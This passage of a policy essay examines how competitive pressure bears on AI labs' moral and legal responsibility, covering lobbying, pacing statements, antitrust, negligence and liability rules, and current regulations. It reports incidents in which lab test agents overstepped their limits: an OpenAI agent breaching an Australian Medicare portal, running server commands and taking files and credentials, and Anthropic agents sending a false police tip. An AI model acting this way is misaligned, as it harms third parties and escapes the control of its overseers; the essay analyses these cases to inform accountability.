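Market pressure isn't much like this. A rival threatens a lab with lost sales, not violence, and the lab can sell something else or close. Its founders also chose to enter the race. Losing a company is serious, but we don't usually let people endanger strangers to avoid it. An employee who would lose a work visa by resigning has a better excuse than the company.

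A lab might reply that the threat is to the public rather than to its profits, because a careless rival would take its place. The lab would then be claiming to have chosen the lesser evil. That is again a justification, and it depends on whether the lab's participation lowers the danger.

The philosopher Joseph Heath gives competition more moral weight. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he compares business to a sport, in which players may do things that would be unkind elsewhere. Society lets a shop ruin the one next door by charging less because price competition generally gives people better and cheaper goods. But the permission covers only competition that has this effect. A factory that undercuts its rivals by dumping waste in a river isn't giving anyone a better product, so Heath thinks it acts wrongly even if the dumping is legal.

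On this view, a lab may cut its prices, hire away a rival's engineers or release a better model, however much this hurts other labs. But it may not skip a test that protects outsiders to gain a month, because it would be profiting from an externality. A rival's decision to skip the test doesn't excuse the lab, because it doesn't change the purpose of competition.

Competition from such a rival does make the rule harder to follow. If only the careful labs obey it, they may lose the market to the careless ones, and outsiders may end up no safer. A law that binds every lab would solve this, and one of Heath's rules for companies is not to oppose regulation meant to correct a market failure. Under Heath's rule, a lab should be judged on its lobbying as much as on its testing.

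### Did the labs help create the pressure?

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that it is the labs' "fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He argues that the labs spent years stalling meaningful regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 is a good test of this charge because most of the main labs took a position on it. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin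 Newsom vetoed it.

The companies' later records also differ:

- OpenAI asked the White House in 2025 for a federal policy that would override state AI laws, although Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that the government should license powerful models. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says the company has also tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports.
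- Google also asked in 2025 for federal rules to override state ones.
- Meta set up a political fund that year to support state candidates who favored lighter regulation of AI.
- xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data.
- Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But its draft federal bill in October 2026 would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz didn't consider it clearly better than passing nothing.

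Bores isn't a neutral source. He sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and a political fund whose donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against him.

Lobbying totals don't show whether a company spent its money supporting a measure, such as an audit law, or opposing it. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026) reports that AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic set new company highs for federal lobbying spending in early 2026.

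Tegmark's charge is fair to the companies that fought SB 1047, which needed only the governor's signature to become law. They can't reasonably complain that nothing forces their rivals to be careful. The charge is less fair to Anthropic, although it did ask for a weaker bill. We can't tell how much a state law would have slowed the race, and no American law would bind a Chinese lab. The Trump administration has mostly resisted binding rules, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the US couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

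### If a lab can't stop alone

A lab that says it would slow down if everyone else did implies that it would prefer a common rule. If it then works against such a rule, or does nothing to get one, we have good reason to doubt the excuse. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, demands that labs change their circumstances, and he addresses this to leaders who say they "can't stop the train" but say they can race more safely than their competitors.

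By late 2026 several labs had publicly called for limits. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The next month, employees of several labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives.

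The statement warned that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. It said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz's account of the statement, reports that in an early count about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but xAI was absent. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording.

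Soares thought the statement was still too soft. It begins with the claim that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a large chance of collapsing, and who start by praising the commute it could provide. Mowshowitz replied that vaguer wording attracted more signatures. Both can be right. The statement made it easier for governments to act, but signing it required very little of a lab, so a lab that signed has met only a small part of what the excuse requires.

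Besides signing a statement, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he also argued that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Anthropic could presumably hire another researcher to do Coxon's work, just as the laboratory could replace George, but a researcher who is easy to replace can still change the debate by leaving. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Glover said people overlook side effects like these.

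Amodei later suggested in a television interview that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately, So8res notes.

In September, five state legislators asked the labs to go further than a petition. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) said the labs had a "moral responsibility" to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, with independent checks, instead of waiting for a law.

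An agreement between rival labs to pause might be illegal. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and courts may refuse to consider their reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that bidding against one another on price would endanger the public. A lab could pause alone without much legal risk. But the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the labs had made an unlawful agreement.

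Antitrust law is therefore a good reason not to sign a pacing agreement now, but not a reason to do nothing. A lab can lobby Congress to require developers to stop at certain danger thresholds, which Felstead thinks would be the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

It can also make an agreement easier to check. OpenAI published figures on how well its underlying models predict text, which labs normally guard closely because they reveal how fast a lab is progressing. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", but notes that OpenAI may expect limits based on that measure to work in its favor.

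### Would the limits serve the leaders?

Critics from very different camps suspect that labs ask for rules to protect themselves. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that a rich company, unlike a ten-person start-up, can afford to comply with complicated rules. In Outlook Business, the AI researcher Gary Marcus dismisses Anthropic's June call for a pause as rhetoric before its stock market listing.

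In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but says all his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead when he made them, and it already did much of the testing he wanted governments to require. Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a lab would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth of what the lab's employees earned, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He points out that supervisors inside banks have power because the government put them there.

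Karpf is right about the evaluators, and Amodei partly agrees, since he wants governments to require other labs to accept them. But Amodei's program goes beyond self-regulation. In June he had proposed requiring outside testing and letting the government block dangerous models. Like SB 53, these rules would exempt most small start-ups, because they would cover only models above a certain amount of computing power.

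A rule can also benefit the company that proposes it and still protect the public. Heath's account suggests judging such a rule by whether it corrects an externality. A requirement to test models for biological weapons risks does, even if Anthropic finds it easy to meet, whereas a requirement to employ 50 compliance lawyers mostly keeps competitors out.

Marcus's suspicion looks weaker than it did in June. After its listing, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models. According to Zarkesh, it also delayed its next frontier pre-training run and moved a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work. But these decisions also weaken the labs' excuse, as OpenAI's pauses did. If Anthropic can slow down this much while its rivals continue, it could probably have slowed down somewhat earlier.

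The kind of limit a lab supports would reveal more about its motives than whether it supports limits at all. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its rivals. A law that stopped all capability research for a year would preserve that lead, while a law that allowed every lab to reach Anthropic's current level but go no further would let its rivals catch up. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic would find it hard to support a rule that reduced its lead, and that it would always have reasonable objections to the details.

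## Who is responsible when every party is under pressure?

People in and around a lab can each blame pressure from someone else. An engineer who skips a test can point to the launch date, and the executive who set the date can point to investors. The investors owe returns to the savers whose money they manage, while politicians worry about losing to China. All of these explanations can be true at once, in which case nobody seems responsible for the result.

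### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for it.

Suppose a lab has four checks on its agents, each run by a different manager, and each check misses one dangerous action in ten. If the checks fail independently, a dangerous action gets past all four once in 10,000 times. With a launch approaching, every manager trims their check until it misses three in ten. Dangerous actions now get through 81 times in 10,000. But each manager can truthfully say that their cut alone would have raised the rate only from 1 to 3 in 10,000.

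Thompson rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, because a leader may have had no way of knowing what happened. A leader who publicly takes full responsibility can also end the search for what everyone else did. Blaming the whole organization equally is no better, since it treats a manager who objected like one who didn't. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. In the example, a manager who didn't know about the other cuts has a partial excuse, but an executive who approved all four has no excuse.

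Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, and that misbehaving models could undermine this work. If AI-written code weakens a check, the last person involved may be a reviewer who had to approve 500 changes that day. It makes more sense to blame whoever decided that one reviewer was enough. Chakravorti wants companies to disclose who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

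An organization can also decide in advance who will answer for a failure. Australian government guidance, *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, advises organizations to name an executive who is accountable for the risks from the organization's own use of AI and from attacks by others. This helps only if the executive can stop a project, because otherwise they would take the blame for failures they had no power to prevent.

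### Fault, and the duty to change things

Even if we knew who did what, punishing them might leave the pressure in place. If a lab fires a manager for cutting a test, the next manager will face the same launch date.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young discussed this problem in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), with dangerous clothing factories as her main example. A factory owner who locks the fire exits is at fault, and a court can punish him. But if brands keep buying from whichever factory is cheapest, another owner will have the same reason to neglect safety. Young argued that brands and shoppers share a responsibility to change this system together because they help sustain it, even though they may have broken no law. She distinguished this responsibility for future action from liability for past wrongdoing.

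She thought people's share of responsibility depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others. For AI labs, what people know also matters, because outsiders often can't see the danger. The table compares the main groups by power, knowledge and benefit.

| | Power | Knowledge | Benefit | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Set budgets and launch dates | See most test results | Often very large shareholdings | Stop when checks fail, and support rules for every lab |
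| Directors | Can replace the chief executive | Depend on managers | Fees, and sometimes shares | Ask for bad news and get outside advice |
| Staff | Can object, report or leave | Often learn of problems first | Pay and shares | Pass on what they know |
| Investors | Can refuse to provide money | Usually little | Profits | Ask for safety figures and accept delays |
| Customers | Can change supplier | Know how products fail in use | Useful products | Report failures and, if large, demand safety terms in contracts |
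| Governments | Can bind every lab | Depend mostly on labs | Tax, investment and military uses | Make rules and secure their own systems |

Executives have a lot of all three, so they owe the most. A junior engineer may know more about a particular fault but can't delay a launch, so the engineer's main duty is to make sure that someone who can delay it knows about the fault. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot owes much less than a bank that could make incident reports a condition of a large contract. Governments have the most power over the race itself and can require labs to share what they know.

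Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), objected that Young was too reluctant to blame people. She argued that someone who had a duty to act last year and did nothing is at fault now. The objection is convincing, and it means that a lab's excuse can stop being valid over time. Before July 2026, an executive might have thought it unlikely that test agents would attack outside companies, but one who left test agents unmonitored after the attack on Hugging Face would have known the danger.

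### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

A month before that attack, an OpenAI agent got into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that OpenAI had asked an internal model how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When the agent couldn't find the figure, it ran commands on the server, took internal files and left some of its own behind. OpenAI's models also accessed three other agencies' websites without permission that month. OpenAI said the models took no records about individual patients or crimes.

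The table combines Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and texts tabled in parliament, with Guardian reporting that appears in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent breaches the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
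| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips |
| September 11 | Services Australia reads the email |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
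| September 23 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breach |

OpenAI was in the best position to prevent it. The company chose to let a model without the usual safeguards reach the live internet, and nobody there was watching closely enough to stop the agent.

Services Australia could probably have prevented it too. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined old copies of the site and found that its code sent visitors to an entrance that needed no login. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told him it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Martin wrote before OpenAI published its account, but the two versions are compatible. Even if the site let anyone in, a visitor looking for statistics should not have run commands on its server. The government later ordered departments to urgently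 review their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia about the breach. Apparently nobody at the company noticed it for about the first 55 days, which was a failure of monitoring. Its security team then knew for at least 29 days before the company told the agency. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. Waiting may be sensible for a minor bug, but here it left a government website open to the same attack for another month.

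We don't know who at OpenAI decided to wait. Bot Mutiny reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and said Altman didn't mention the breach. Altman may have kept quiet about it, or his staff may not have told him.

OpenAI apologized for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology at a parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately, and it is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. These changes matter more than the apology, which OpenAI made as a company, without identifying any individual's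 decision.

OpenAI's first email also shows the drawback of reporting early. In it, the company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Stanciuc reports that the agent stole some. A company can deal with this by labeling an early report as preliminary and correcting it later.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has been slow to respond to an incident. At the same inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company would have told the government within days. Three days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, one had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

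Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the Medicare breach. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's initial disclosure too slow and criticized how the company made it. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and wasn't ready to recognize an incident like this one, and that nobody considered the wider implications early enough.

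The review says that market incentives push companies to develop AI quickly, and that regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. That is a reasonable view of the industry, but no public evidence shows that a rival or an investor caused this breach or the delay in reporting it.

The government is under commercial pressure as well. The review recommends that it keep encouraging frontier labs to set up research and training in Australia, which would give it more influence over them. A lab with staff and buildings in the country is easier to regulate, but ministers may hesitate to punish it in case it moves its investment elsewhere.

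### What a court would ask

Companies can easily ignore moral duties, but courts can make them pay for carelessness. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide who should pay for a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk. A tug's crew had adjusted the barge's mooring lines, but the attendant who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours.

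Hand wrote that carelessness depends on three things: the burden of a precaution, *B*, the probability of an accident, *P*, and the size of the loss, *L*. An owner who leaves out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

If a precaution reduces the danger without removing it, its cost should be compared with the expected harm it prevents. The court found the barge's owner partly at fault, and so reduced the compensation the owner could collect from the others.

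The same reasoning could apply to the Medicare breach. Suppose keeping test agents off the live internet would cost OpenAI $2 million a year and prevent an average of $5 million in harm. Suppose also that Services Australia could have closed the open entrance for $50,000 and prevented $200,000 in harm. Both would then be negligent, so neither could avoid liability by blaming the other, and a court could divide the loss between them.

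OpenAI could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals tested agents in the same way. The owners of tugs without working radios tried that defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), and Judge Learned Hand rejected it, writing that "courts must in the end say what is required". But if one lab isolates its test agents and continues to do good research, victims can use this as evidence that the precaution was practical for other labs too.

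Hand's test is much harder to apply to a catastrophe, because nobody knows *P*. A lab that publishes its own estimate may be helping the people who sue it. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A lab shouldn't be better off in court for never estimating the danger, so judges would have to ask what a careful lab would have known.

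Victims also need a measurable loss. The Medicare breach seems to have done little direct damage, so ordinary compensation would be small, however badly the company had behaved.

Criminal law is hard to apply for a different reason. Hacking offenses usually require someone to have acted deliberately, and no one at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agent to break in. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that Australia's government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include options for a "failure to prevent" offense. Australia has had a similar offense for foreign bribery since 2024. If someone working for a company pays a bribe for its benefit, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it.

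A similar law for AI would directly address the problem of many hands. Prosecutors wouldn't have to find an employee who intended the harm, and the company would have to show that it had taken proper precautions.

### Harm too large for a lab to pay

Lawsuits are a weak deterrent if the harm is greater than everything the company owns. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

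Suppose a lab worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. A $200 million precaution would halve that chance, preventing $500 million in expected harm. The lab owes the precaution under Hand's test because it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

But the lab can't lose more than $100 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it, so spending $200 million saves it only $50 million. If it cares only about profit, it won't take the precaution, even if the courts work perfectly and victims always win.

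In the example, the lab has to pay for any disaster it causes. If it had to pay only when it was negligent, taking the precaution would remove its liability entirely and save it $100 million, but that still wouldn't be enough.

A lab would need to have at least $400 billion to lose before the precaution paid for itself. Anthropic's market value is now over $1 trillion, so by these made-up figures its shareholders should want the precaution. But most of that value depends on future sales and would disappear in a disaster, so victims could collect far less. And if the possible harm were $10 trillion, even Anthropic's owners would ignore most of it.

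Insurance could solve the problem in principle. If the law required the lab to insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. The lab would then spend $200 million to save $500 million. The insurer would also have good reason to inspect the lab, since it would have to pay if the lab had only pretended to take the precaution.

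However, the insurer has to be able to pay, and Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned investors even the whole insurance industry might be unable to. This should worry potential victims, who might not be compensated, more than it worries investors.

The US partly addresses this problem in nuclear power by making reactor owners share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each owner must buy insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, every owner contributes up to about $160 million per reactor. Owners therefore have a reason to care about one another's safety. A similar pool for AI labs might lead them to demand better precautions from their rivals. But the nuclear pool would provide only about $16 billion, and the act limits what the industry has to pay.

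Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggests making labs pay before a catastrophe happens, while they still have the money. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If an escaped agent did $5 million of damage but might have caused a disaster too large for anyone to insure, a court could make the lab pay for that risk too. The main difficulty is that a jury would have to guess how close the accident came to being a disaster.

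### What the current rules change

Governments can also act before anyone is hurt. By December 2026, several rules covered frontier labs or were about to, and these rules affect different incentives.

| Rule | What it does | Incentive it changes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Requires a public safety framework and incident reports within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers | Makes it riskier to break promises or silence staff | Labs largely choose how strict their frameworks are |
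| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Requires a safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Makes it riskier to hide or delay bad news | Fines reach only $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Requires yearly independent audits | Makes it harder to claim credit for work a lab hasn't done | Audits don't start until 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with fines for frontier models since August 2026 | Lets the European Commission restrict sales and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Makes carelessness less profitable | Largely exempts research before a model goes on sale |
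| White House Accord, signed in September 2026 | Commits six companies to safety controls and audits | Puts their reputations at stake | No penalties |

The size of a fine matters. In the example of the $100 billion lab, the precaution cost $150 million more than it saved. If the lab's annual revenue were $30 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $900 million. The lab would take the precaution if skipping it carried more than a one-in-six chance of that fine. A $1 million fine wouldn't change the decision even if it were certain. New York's law therefore has to work mainly by ensuring that the public and officials learn what has gone wrong, so that customers, courts and politicians can respond.

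Reporting deadlines would have helped only partly in Australia. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day limit would have brought the report forward by two weeks. But both periods start when a company discovers an incident, so neither would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI documented the breach. A deadline by itself can even give a lab a reason to search less thoroughly for incidents, so lawmakers need to combine it with audits or monitoring requirements.

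California's law also requires reports only for certain incidents, mostly deaths, injuries, catastrophes and models deceiving their developers in dangerous ways, so the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have qualified. Even if it had, the law would have required a report to Californian officials, not to Services Australia. The Australian review recommends considering a broader rule, with time limits for reporting misaligned behavior and cyber incidents involving agents. OpenAI says it would support mandatory reporting.

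The EU's larger fines may not apply to this kind of incident either, because the agent was running on an unreleased model during training and testing. The research exemption made more sense when an unfinished model couldn't do much outside the lab.

The Accord's strength is that it covers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at once. It has four layers of safety controls and audits but no limit on speed, so it isn't the kind of common rule Gan modelled. Reuters reported that the companies have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. An auditor who finds a serious problem could embarrass a lab, but only if the finding becomes public or reaches someone who can act on it.

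### Who pays for the rules

Critics object that these rules are expensive and protect the biggest companies. Labs may have to write similar reports for several governments with different deadlines, and some of the people who write them would otherwise be testing models. Much of the cost is also the same regardless of a company's size.

If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a lab that earns $500 million but only about 0.03% for one that earns $30 billion. Start-ups are largely exempt in California and New York, so the burden is heaviest, relative to revenue, for a company just above the $500 million revenue limit. Such a company may also be the most likely to challenge the leaders. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties as a company grows and accepting one report for several states.

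Requiring labs to carry enough insurance would do much more to protect the leaders from competition. If every lab had to prove that it could pay $400 billion, only a few companies in the world could develop AI. Basing the requirement on how dangerous a lab's models are would be fairer, because a small company with a weak model would need little cover. But a new company that wanted to build a frontier model would still need rich backers.

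Critics can fairly ask lawmakers to apply Hand's test to their own rules. An audit that costs $10 million is worth requiring if it prevents $100 million in expected harm, but not if it prevents only $3 million. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm most of these rules prevent, partly because labs have only recently had to report incidents.
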